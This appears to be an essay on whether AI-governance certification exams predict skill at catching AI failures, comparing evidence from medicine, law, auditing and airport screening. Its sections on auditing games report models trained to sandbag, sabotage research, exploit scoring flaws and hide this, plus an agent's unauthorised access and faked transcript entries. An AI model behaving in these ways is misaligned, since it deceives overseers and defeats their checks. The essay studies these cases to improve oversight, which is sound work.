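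This gives the AI certifying bodies a defence that does not depend on scores. A popular certification determines what many people in the field study, and some of them may do better work as a result. The same argument makes gaps in the syllabus more serious. If candidates for the AIGP never read about AI systems that cheat on tasks or recognise when they are being tested, a chance to prepare them for such systems has been missed, even if the exam samples the rest of the job fairly.

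IAPP may have created a similar natural experiment in 2025, when it removed some technical content from the AIGP. Researchers could compare the work of people who passed shortly before the change with the work of people who passed shortly after it. They would first need a good measure of that work, and the difference would probably be small, because the AIGP changed much less than the Series 66 did.

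The finance result only partly carries over to AI oversight, because the advisers refrained from misconduct of their own, while an overseer has to find faults in someone else's system. An exam that made overseers more willing to report a bad result just before a product launch would be valuable, but they would still have to notice the result first. Leaving a bad firm may protect an adviser's reputation, but it is a poor model for oversight, because an overseer who resigns quietly leaves the system running with one fewer person to criticize it.

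An employer could also provide the teaching without the exam. The exam adds a deadline and a reason to finish the reading, which may matter a good deal to busy people. But if most of the benefit comes from preparation, an employee who studied properly but narrowly failed may have gained almost as much as one who narrowly passed.

### Auditors and restatements

Auditing is the profession closest to AI audit, so evidence on the CISA, ISACA's older certification, would be especially useful. No published study seems to compare CISA scores with the quality of holders' later audits. The certificate may still have value, but without such a study, employers can't treat its long history as proof that ISACA's exams predict good auditing.

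Financial auditing at least has a plausible outcome to compare exam scores with, the restatement. A company that discovers a serious error in its published accounts may have to issue a restatement to correct them. The auditor who approved the original accounts probably either missed the error or saw it and let it pass.

However, restatements are too rare to be a good measure of one auditor's competence. Suppose that one set of accounts in ten contains a serious error, that good auditors catch 80% of these errors and weaker ones 60%, and that half of the missed errors later lead to restatements. Good auditors would then have 10 restatements per 1,000 audits and weaker ones 20. With ten clients a year, a good auditor would average one restatement every ten years, and a weaker one would average one every five. A researcher with records of thousands of audits could detect this difference, but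 an employer looking at one auditor's record could not.

A restatement is also easy to blame on the wrong auditor. A new auditor who finds a predecessor's mistake may cause a restatement by doing the job well. And because auditors usually work in teams, it is hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake, just as it is with a death in hospital.

### Which of these measures AI oversight could use

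| Criterion | Main weakness | Nearest counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' ratings | Raters disagree and may reward likeable people | Ratings by managers and fellow reviewers |
| Public discipline | Rare, slow and dependent on complaints | Loss of a certification |
| Recorded misconduct | Reveals wrongdoing more readily than poor work | Apparently no public register |
| Restatements | Someone has to discover the error | Corrections to evaluations and incident reports |

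The Nevada method of collecting ratings would work for AI oversight with a new list of skills, and the certifying bodies could start using it now. But a manager who doesn't know how to read an agent's transcripts can't rate how well someone else reads them. Researchers would need raters who had seen the work and could judge it, and there may be few.

Discipline and misconduct records depend on an authority that receives complaints and can punish people. About one in twelve investment advisers listed in a public database has misconduct on record. AI overseers have no general licensing body, and losing a voluntary certification doesn't stop anyone from working. People harmed by an AI system will seldom know who was responsible for overseeing it, so few could complain about that person.

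Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, have the most promising counterpart in AI oversight. Anthropic did something much like this when it found the fourth case of unauthorised access by Claude, which its first search had missed. But counting published corrections would penalise more careful organisations, because one that never rechecks its findings will have none to publish.

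Researchers could avoid this problem by having a second team repeat a random sample of completed reviews, without knowing who had done them or whether that person was certified, and count the serious faults the first reviewer had missed. If certified reviewers missed a serious fault in 10% of reviews and uncertified ones in 20%, about 200 reviews from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need somewhat more reviews if the same people did several. By comparison, detecting the difference in sanctions that Rozema reports would take about 4,700 lawyers in each group and 25 years of waiting.

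The second team would miss some faults too. This would matter most if its members had studied the same syllabus as the certified reviewers, because both groups might then overlook whatever the syllabus leaves out.

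## Knowing about AI failures and catching them

Knowing about a type of AI failure may help an overseer notice it, since people rarely look for problems they have never heard of. But noticing a failure among thousands of ordinary records also depends on how well the overseer can tell bad records from good ones, and on how suspicious a record has to look before they flag it. Psychologists measure these two factors separately, using signal detection theory. An employer who hires an overseer because of a knowledge exam assumes that someone who can describe a failure will also notice it.

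### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

When an overseer flags a bad record, that is a hit. When they flag a good one, it is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each record gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Bad records look more suspicious on average, but some good ones look worse than some bad ones, so the overseer needs a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. Sensitivity is how far apart the good and bad records look to this person, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. (Doctors use the same word for the hit rate alone.)

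If the impressions from good and bad records follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where d′ is sensitivity and z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing.

Suppose that Ruth and Paul each review the same 10,000 records of an AI agent's work, 20 of which contain misaligned behaviour.

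| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Bad records flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Good records flagged | 499 | About 100 |
| Share of flagged records that are bad | 3% | 9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Most of the difference between Ruth's and Paul's hit rates comes from her lower threshold. If she raised it until her false-alarm rate matched Paul's, her hit rate would drop to about 56%. Which of them an employer should prefer depends on the job. Ruth finds six more bad records than Paul, but this takes about 405 extra checks, or 67 for each extra find. That much extra work is easy to justify if the records might show an agent breaking into another company's systems, and hard to justify if the worst they might show is a badly formatted report.

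No knowledge question would tell Ruth and Paul apart, because both may know exactly what misaligned behaviour is. Someone who flagged 5% of the records at random would catch one of the 20 on average, and could know the syllabus as well as either of them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, shows why researchers need both rates. An AI system gave participants correct advice 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, they overrode more of the wrong advice than with another (43.8% compared with 35.4%), but they also overrode more of the correct advice (32.2% compared with 22.6%). By the formula above, sensitivity was about 0.3 with the first version and 0.4 with the second, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad with either, although the interface changed how readily they accepted advice.

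### Why people miss rare faults

An overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally serious, should raise the threshold for flagging a record as bad records become rarer. With a sensitivity of 2.5, the best threshold gives a hit rate of 89% when half the records are bad, 64% when one in ten is, and 11% when only 20 in 10,000 are. In the last case, the overseer would find about two of the 20 bad records and raise about one false alarm, even though their ability to tell good records from bad hasn't changed.

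This threshold would be poor for catching misaligned behaviour, but an organisation could easily encourage it. Ruth makes 503 mistakes, of which 499 are false alarms and four are misses, whereas someone who flagged nothing would make 20, all of them misses. A manager who complains about every false alarm is in effect asking her to miss more real cases.

Airport baggage screeners face the same difficulty. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of their work, discusses low prevalence and conservative decision thresholds. Because attention can also lapse during a long search, the European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, researchers know little about how performance changes over that time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.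 No comparable limit seems to exist for people who read AI agents' transcripts.

The rarity of faults also matters when interpreting experiments on AI oversight. To get enough data, researchers typically make the AI wrong in a quarter to half of cases, which gives participants good reason to be suspicious. Participants would probably miss a larger share of faults that appeared only once in 500 records. But people may try harder at work than in an experiment where nothing is at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments in this field use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

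### Training and warnings that did not prevent mistakes

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the model.

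Physicians with the normal recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

Training in critical evaluation therefore did not fully protect the physicians. The trial can't show whether it partly protected them, because everyone had taken the course. The trial may also overstate automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on the same three cases, so a physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely would probably also have scored lower than that group. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the difference in scores came from following bad advice and how much from not having good advice.

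Puppart and Aru (2025) tested instruction more directly in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, pupils who had read the text also ignored more of the correct ones.

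If the text had made pupils more cautious in general, they should have rejected more of the wrong advice too. Either the study was too small to detect such an increase, or the text made them suspicious of correct advice in particular. One short text is much less than the 30 hours of study that IAPP recommends for the AIGP, so a longer course might do better. But the pupils learned the kind of thing that knowledge exams test, and it didn't help them with the puzzles.

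The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people who knew about a specific fault in the AI system advising them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some worked alone, some received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and some received advice from a "generic" system that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

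The professionals followed the generic system just as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. But even when either system clearly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

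The warning did not change what people did, but they may still have noticed the discrimination. The researchers paid them according to how well the applicants they chose performed, and most would have earned more by following either system every time. In later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI system. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends training, clear guidelines, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test training. Overseers who spot a fault still need a reason to act on it, and a knowledge exam gives little information about whether they will.

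### Checking carefully but missing the fault

The goal was clearer in the experiment that Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent wrote correct code, on two its code failed an automatic check, and on two its code passed the check despite a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code, so all the participants knew how such a defect could go undetected.

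They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than run the required check, but much of what they did could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to calculate a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

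Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases. In five of these, they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They also fixed two defects without a targeted test. Most of the failures therefore came earlier, when participants were deciding what to test. A multiple-choice question could test whether someone knows why passing a check does not prove that code is correct, but these participants had already read the explanation.

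Their suspicion also seems to have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with people raising their threshold when an agent seems reliable.

### Expertise in the task and familiarity with AI

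In several experiments, people who knew the underlying job better caught more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as advanced in Python fixed more than three times the share of hidden defects that beginners did.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience made little difference when the suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have revealed its benefit.

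*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When an AI system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. The table shows how often people were right despite the AI's mistake.

| Task | Less expertise | More expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 19.8% (inexperienced) | 45.5% (very experienced) |
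| Fixing hidden defects in code | 16.7% (beginners) | 57.1% (advanced) |
| Decisions about tutoring | 24.5% (lay participants) | 34.0% (tutors) |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 trainee radiologists, found a still larger effect. More advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by 91%. For example, if half of the less advanced trainees followed a misleading estimate, only about 8% of the more advanced ones would. The sample was small, and the trainees read written descriptions of scans instead of the scans.

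Familiarity with AI does not seem to help as much. In the coding experiment, people who often used AI agents fixed no more defects than people who rarely did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them did worse, while digitally literate and sceptical people did better, so some kinds of general knowledge may help. Trusting the chatbot was an advantage when it was right, which suggests that trust mainly affected people's thresholds for accepting its answers.

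Knowledge of AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports an experiment in which people with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. An overseer who is wrongly sure of a result may see little reason to ask for a second opinion.

These results suggest that an experienced radiologist would oversee the hospital's scan-reading tool better than someone who has only studied AI governance. They are weaker evidence about overseeing AI agents, because the underlying job is less clear. Someone who investigates a coding agent needs to understand code, but may also need to know how agents tamper with records, which few programmers have had reason to learn.

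### Training that improved detection

Some training does help people catch errors. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 US intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged another 40. The trainer showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out signs of AI generation such as malformed hands, inconsistent shadows and objects that could not work. Half of the analysts saw the two sets of 40 in reverse order, so easier images in the second set could not explain an improvement.

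Accuracy rose nine percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 2.7 to 15.4 points). Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose about 14 points. Since about half of the images were real, accuracy on AI-generated ones must have risen roughly four points. The analysts therefore mistook fewer real images for fakes without missing more fakes, so they became better at telling the two apart. If they had only become less inclined to call images fake, they would have missed more fakes.

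However, every analyst received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 40 images. They also took the second test immediately after training, when the examples were fresh. Even so, the result is encouraging for people who want to train overseers, and it suggests trying examples with feedback. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a written checklist of visual signs, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. An exam syllabus is more like that checklist than like the 57 images.

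Feedback also seems to help. Halfway through the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but chose better tests and understood the results better. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the improvement. Participants also remained almost as confident as before, even when they missed a defect.

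Better information during the work can also help overseers. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the improvement came from the added information.

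*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a less successful aid, an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

None of these experiments compared people's scores on a certification exam with the errors they caught. Such comparisons may be rare because of how people usually judge AI training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, write that evidence for AI literacy training of educators rests largely on self-report, knowledge tests or interviews, which reveal little about whether people use what they learned. Kamali and colleagues likewise cite a review that found most AI literacy surveys rely on self-ratings. We therefore can't tell from the studies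 of AI literacy and familiarity how well a good knowledge exam would predict whether people catch AI errors.

### How airports test X-ray screeners

Airport security is probably the closest established example of testing people's ability to find rare threats. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether to let each one through. Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement*, distinguish the visual knowledge this requires from the visual ability. Screeners need the knowledge to tell which objects are forbidden and what they look like on an X-ray, and the ability to recognise them from unusual angles, behind other objects and in cluttered bags.

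The best argument for testing knowledge in AI oversight is that people can miss a failure they have never learned about. A screener who has never seen an X-ray of a bomb's detonator may look straight at one and pass the bag, however good their eyesight. A reviewer who has never heard of faked transcripts may similarly miss one. But the screener's knowledge is mostly visual memory, so someone could recite the list of forbidden objects and still fail to recognise one seen end-on. Schwaninger and colleagues measure this knowledge with the Prohibited Items Test, which uses X-ray images.

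The X-Ray Object Recognition Test measures visual ability, and airports can use it to choose among applicants before training them. CASRA (2012), a Swiss research centre that offers the test, reports that screeners with higher scores later detected more fake threats at work. CASRA (2020) reports that these abilities vary substantially between people and are thought to be fairly stable, and that screeners hired with the test perform better than those hired without it. If something similar holds for AI oversight, training may not make up for choosing the wrong people. But CASRA has a commercial interest in the result, and the relationship could be weak even if it is statistically significant.

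The fake threats come from threat image projection, a system many airports use to measure their screeners' performance. It adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to earlier suggestions for people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products. The system tests screeners during ordinary work, which is the top level of Miller's pyramid. It also makes threats less rare, which may discourage screeners from setting their thresholds too high.

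According to the thesis on X-ray inspection, researchers have not confirmed that data from threat image projection are reliable and valid. Chance can affect a screener's score. A screener who detects 80% of threats in the long run could easily find 13 to 19 of 20 fake ones, and one who detects 50% could find six to 14. An airport would therefore need many more than 20 fakes to rank its staff fairly. The fakes may also be easier or harder to spot than real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues have studied the method as a measure of screeners' performance, decades after the idea first appeared.

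Researchers do not agree on the best way to calculate sensitivity either. A study of 124 screeners, described by CASRA (2019), compared d′ with two alternatives. One of them, d<sub>a</sub> with a slope of 0.5, assumes that impressions from threats vary twice as much as those from harmless bags. If that were true for Ruth and Paul, Ruth would be clearly better, with a sensitivity of about 2.1 compared with Paul's 1.5. At Paul's false-alarm rate, she would catch about 69% of the bad records, compared with his 50%. An examiner could test which assumption fits by asking people to rate how suspicious each record looks, because the ratings show how they would perform at several thresholds.

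Airports also combine these methods with practice. Schwaninger and Wales report better detection after a year of training with software that becomes harder as a screener improves. QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*, which gets new images every year, has separate sections on recognising threats, recognising everyday items and answering knowledge questions. The everyday items matter because a screener who can't identify a harmless object may raise a false alarm. Of these three sections, only the knowledge questions have an equivalent in the AIGP and AAIA exams.

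## Tests in which the candidate does the work

In a performance test, candidates do the work, or a simulation of it, instead of choosing among written answers. For example, an X-ray screener might be tested on X-ray images, which is much the same as what they do at work. A performance test in AI oversight could show whether candidates find failures, as well as whether they know about them. But other professions have used performance tests for decades, with mixed results.

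### Why a few cases are not enough

People who do well on one case often do badly on the next, even when the two are similar. A law student may research one issue very well and misunderstand a related one. Kane, writing in The Bar Examiner in 2005, calls this task specificity and says that researchers consistently find it in performance tests. Task specificity helps explain why the early bedside examinations of medical students were so unreliable. Better observers would have solved only part of the problem. Kane reports that the variation remains even when teams of well-trained examiners do the rating, because the performances themselves vary.

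Extra examiners therefore help much less than extra cases. Suppose that 20% of the variation in scores on a single case comes from real differences in general skill, 60% from how each candidate happens to do on that case, and 20% from the examiner. A score from one case and one examiner then has a reliability of 0.20. If four examiners rate the same case, the reliability rises only to 0.24. If each of the four rates a different case, it rises to 0.50.

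When scores on any two cases have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with n cases:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table uses a correlation of 0.2, as in the example, and assumes that each case takes 90 minutes.

| Cases | Reliability | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 24 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 54 |

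The test would need to last three eight-hour days to reach 0.8, Kane's lower limit for exams with serious consequences. After a full day on four cases, half of the variation in scores would still be due to luck. The same formula gives a correlation of only about 0.04 between scores on any two multiple-choice questions in the US bar exam. One question is a much poorer measure than one case, but candidates can answer 200 questions in a day.

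### Practical exams in medicine and law

Examiners in medicine have tried to fit in more cases by using short encounters with people who play patients. The candidate goes from room to room, examining a knee in one and asking about a cough in the next. Geoff Norman, a Canadian researcher in medical education, wrote in The Bar Examiner (2008) that about 15,000 applicants a year took such an exam for a licence in the United States or Canada. Both countries have since dropped these exams.

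Norman was sceptical that these exams measured competence better than written ones. He cited a study by Paul Ram and colleagues, who filmed doctors seeing their real patients and compared the quality of the consultations with two sets of exam scores. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.41 for a test with 250 multiple-choice questions, and between 0.23 and 0.41 for a practical exam with eight simulated patients. Eight patients is a small sample, so a longer practical exam might have correlated more strongly with the quality of consultations, but it would also have cost more.

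Norman also argues that expertise consists mostly of knowledge. When researchers filmed students and experienced doctors with simulated patients, both groups formed hunches within a minute or two and worked in much the same way, but the doctors' hunches were better. This supports testing what people know. However, the knowledge Norman describes includes knowledge gained from experience, which a 30-hour course in AI governance can't supply. He accepts that practical parts may be worth adding to a multiple-choice exam, as long as they don't replace it.

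Some evidence on how much a practical test adds to a written exam comes from law. In *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (RAND, 1983), Klein studied 485 applicants who took a bar exam and a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks, and concluded that the two measured similar but not identical skills. A bar exam is therefore a partial substitute for watching people do legal work. The same could be true of exams in AI oversight, but nobody seems to have given both kinds of test to one group of candidates.

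Weatherford describes the three-part licensing exam for lawyers that Nevada's supreme court approved in May 2025 to replace a written exam lasting two and a half days. Candidates will answer 100 multiple-choice questions on core legal subjects and do 40 to 60 hours of supervised work with clients, both of which they can complete at law school. They will also take a six-hour test in which they write documents such as memos and briefs, using a small library of legal materials.

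This mixture seems sensible because the questions cover many subjects and the six-hour test shows whether candidates can use sources they haven't memorised. But if that test consists of four 90-minute tasks, its reliability by itself would be only 0.5, based on the figures in the table. There also seems to be no evidence yet that the new exam predicts how well people practise law.

The supervised work is probably more useful as training than as a test. Kane points out that trainees work in only a few settings, rarely get the riskiest tasks, and have supervisors with different standards. A supervisor who works with someone every day may also struggle to judge them impartially. In medicine, supervisors' ratings did not predict patients' deaths even after the supervisors had observed the doctors for years, so 40 to 60 hours is unlikely to be enough.

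### Planting faults in AI systems

In a planted-fault test, the examiner hides a fault in an AI system or in the records of its work, and the candidate has to find it. AI safety researchers already run such tests, which they call auditing games, mainly to find out how well auditing methods work. One team prepares the systems, and another investigates them without knowing what the first team did.

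Researchers usually plant a fault by training an ordinary language model further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as inventing citations. They may also train it to deny the behaviour when asked. In 2025, Anthropic ran a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim.

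The UK's AI Security Institute later ran a game that was much harder to win. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people investigated five models. Two were sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The other three were harmless, but the researchers had given two of them odd habits as distractions, such as switching languages while reasoning.

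After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The researchers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and let it train the models further, a method that can bring out hidden abilities. The team ended with two of the five correct, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Later analysis suggested that it would probably have corrected two more answers with time to use the method on every model and test.

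*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful audit. Sam Bowman, who helps assess Anthropic's models before release, had two hours to judge five models with the help of an AI auditing agent, which had produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman identified all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and did not flag the two harmless ones. The agent's own summary and scores revealed only one of the three. The agent had recorded evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when combining thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts the agent had rated most worrying. The task was fairly easy, however, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

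The experiment closest to an exam is in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). An expert carried out 10 AI safety research projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions with 33 planted faults in all. Twenty-five people did 104 audits, each of one version. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, complete records, AI assistants, two AI-written audits to start from, and permission to run their own experiments. They estimated how likely sabotage was and submitted up to five guesses about the cause.

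The median estimate was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. If we pick one audit of each kind at random, there is a 59% chance that the sabotaged project got the higher estimate, compared with 50% for guessing. That corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.3 on the scale used earlier for Ruth and Paul. Auditors fully identified a planted fault in 17% of the cases where they could have, and 16 of the 33 faults went completely undetected.

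The large differences in results between these games probably come more from the faults than from the people looking for them. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. The agent's average success rate was 51% when the planting method was easiest for it and 22% when the method was hardest, even though the behaviours were the same. A candidate's score on a planted-fault test therefore means little unless we know how hard the cases were.

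These results also show that performance depends on the task. One version of the agent could only chat with the models, while another could also read transcripts from an automated testing tool. When the models' fault was agreeing with users who were wrong, the version with transcripts found it in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for the chat-only version. But the chat-only version did better on models that withheld information to protect animals, succeeding 60 times compared with 37. An exam with only one of these cases would have ranked the two versions differently depending on which case the examiner chose.

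People can also find one fault and miss others in the same case. In one of the sabotaged projects that Shenoy and colleagues used, four of five auditors fully identified one major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two.

### Why a known answer is valuable

Planted faults can provide the criterion that researchers lack in other professions. The examiner knows what a competent reviewer should find because the examiner planted the error, so there is no need to wait for an accident or rely on a supervisor's opinion.

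Simulated patients also have a diagnosis that the examiner knows, but an actor who describes chest pain has no heart disease for the candidate to detect. A model trained to hold back on tests has a real fault, which the candidate can investigate with the same tools as at work. The examiner can also give every candidate an identical copy and check beforehand that the fault exists. For example, Taylor and colleagues gave each sandbagging model a secret password that unlocked its full ability, and required it to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when it received the password.

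Researchers could check the existing certification exams much more cheaply than medical exams. They could recruit people who had passed the AIGP and people who had failed it, and give them all the same planted-fault test. If AIGP scores and planted-fault scores had a correlation of 0.3, a study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. IAPP and ISACA could run such a study without changing their exams.

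The examiner's answer key is complete only for the planted faults. Honest research also contains mistakes, and ordinary models have odd habits that nobody planted. An auditor who reports one of these may be right, but an examiner who only checks the answer key will count the report as a false alarm. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably tell their auditors' harmful suggestions from useful corrections of unrelated errors. An exam body would need a second group of experts to search each case for unplanted faults beforehand, and a way for candidates to appeal.

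Some questions in AI oversight also have no agreed answer, which makes it hard to plant a clear fault. An examiner can include a scan on which the AI missed a bleed, but fairness has several definitions, and a system can't always satisfy them all. A planted-fault test can show whether someone notices that a hiring system treats two groups differently, but it can't settle whether the difference is unfair.

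### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes it in ways that auditors can sometimes detect directly. The paper also cites evidence that results from "model organisms", which are models with a planted behaviour, depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models.

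Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing. If a model deliberately underperforms without such training, its written reasoning might reveal the plan. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, so someone who is good at finding planted faults may be less good at finding others.

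An exam body could reduce this problem by mixing planted faults with real incidents whose causes are now known. The OpenAI transcripts from July 2026, which have gaps and faked entries, would make a good case if OpenAI released enough of them. If candidates who did well on planted faults also did well on real ones, planted faults would be a much more credible test. However, real cases are scarce, and well-prepared candidates will have read about the famous ones.

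### Leaked cases and AI assistants

Candidates can also learn the cases. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that people can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer. A multiple-choice exam has the same weakness, but one exposed question out of 90 matters much less than one exposed case out of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models, which helps research but makes those models unsuitable for an exam that needs secret cases.

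Exam bodies could plant the same kind of fault in many different settings, so that a candidate who had heard about one version would still have to search for it in another. Some learning from earlier versions would be welcome, such as a habit of checking for missing records. The test is compromised when candidates already know which record is missing in a particular case.

A newer difficulty is that AI tools may find the faults for the candidate. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults without the ability to run experiments, while people with help from older AI models identified 17%. The difference is somewhat uncertain, but a candidate who copied a current model's answer might well outscore one who worked hard. Banning AI assistants would be difficult to enforce and would make the test less like the job, since overseers use them constantly.

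The exam body could instead give everyone the same assistant and include cases where the assistant's report is wrong or incomplete. It could then measure how much each candidate adds to what the assistant finds alone. Bowman's audit shows that a person can add a good deal. Shenoy and colleagues also found that people and AI models caught partly different sets of faults. People fully identified one fault that no model identified even in part. If candidates add nothing on some kinds of cases, an employer may do better to leave those cases to the AI system and test people on whether they can tell when it has failed.

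### What an exam might look like

The following design is an illustration with invented figures. Candidates work through 16 cases of 45 minutes each, for a total of 12 hours over two days. Six cases are evaluation reports with the underlying data, six are records of AI agents' work, and four come from systems in use, such as a hospital's scan-reading tool. Some cases contain one serious planted fault, and the rest contain none. Candidates don't know the proportion, which changes from one sitting to the next.

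For each case, the candidate states the probability p that it contains a serious fault, which earns

1 − 4(p − x)²

points, where x is 1 if there is a planted fault and 0 if there isn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores zero. An answer of 80% earns 0.84 points if there is a fault and loses 1.56 if there is none, so confident mistakes are expensive. On average, candidates score best by stating the probability they actually believe.

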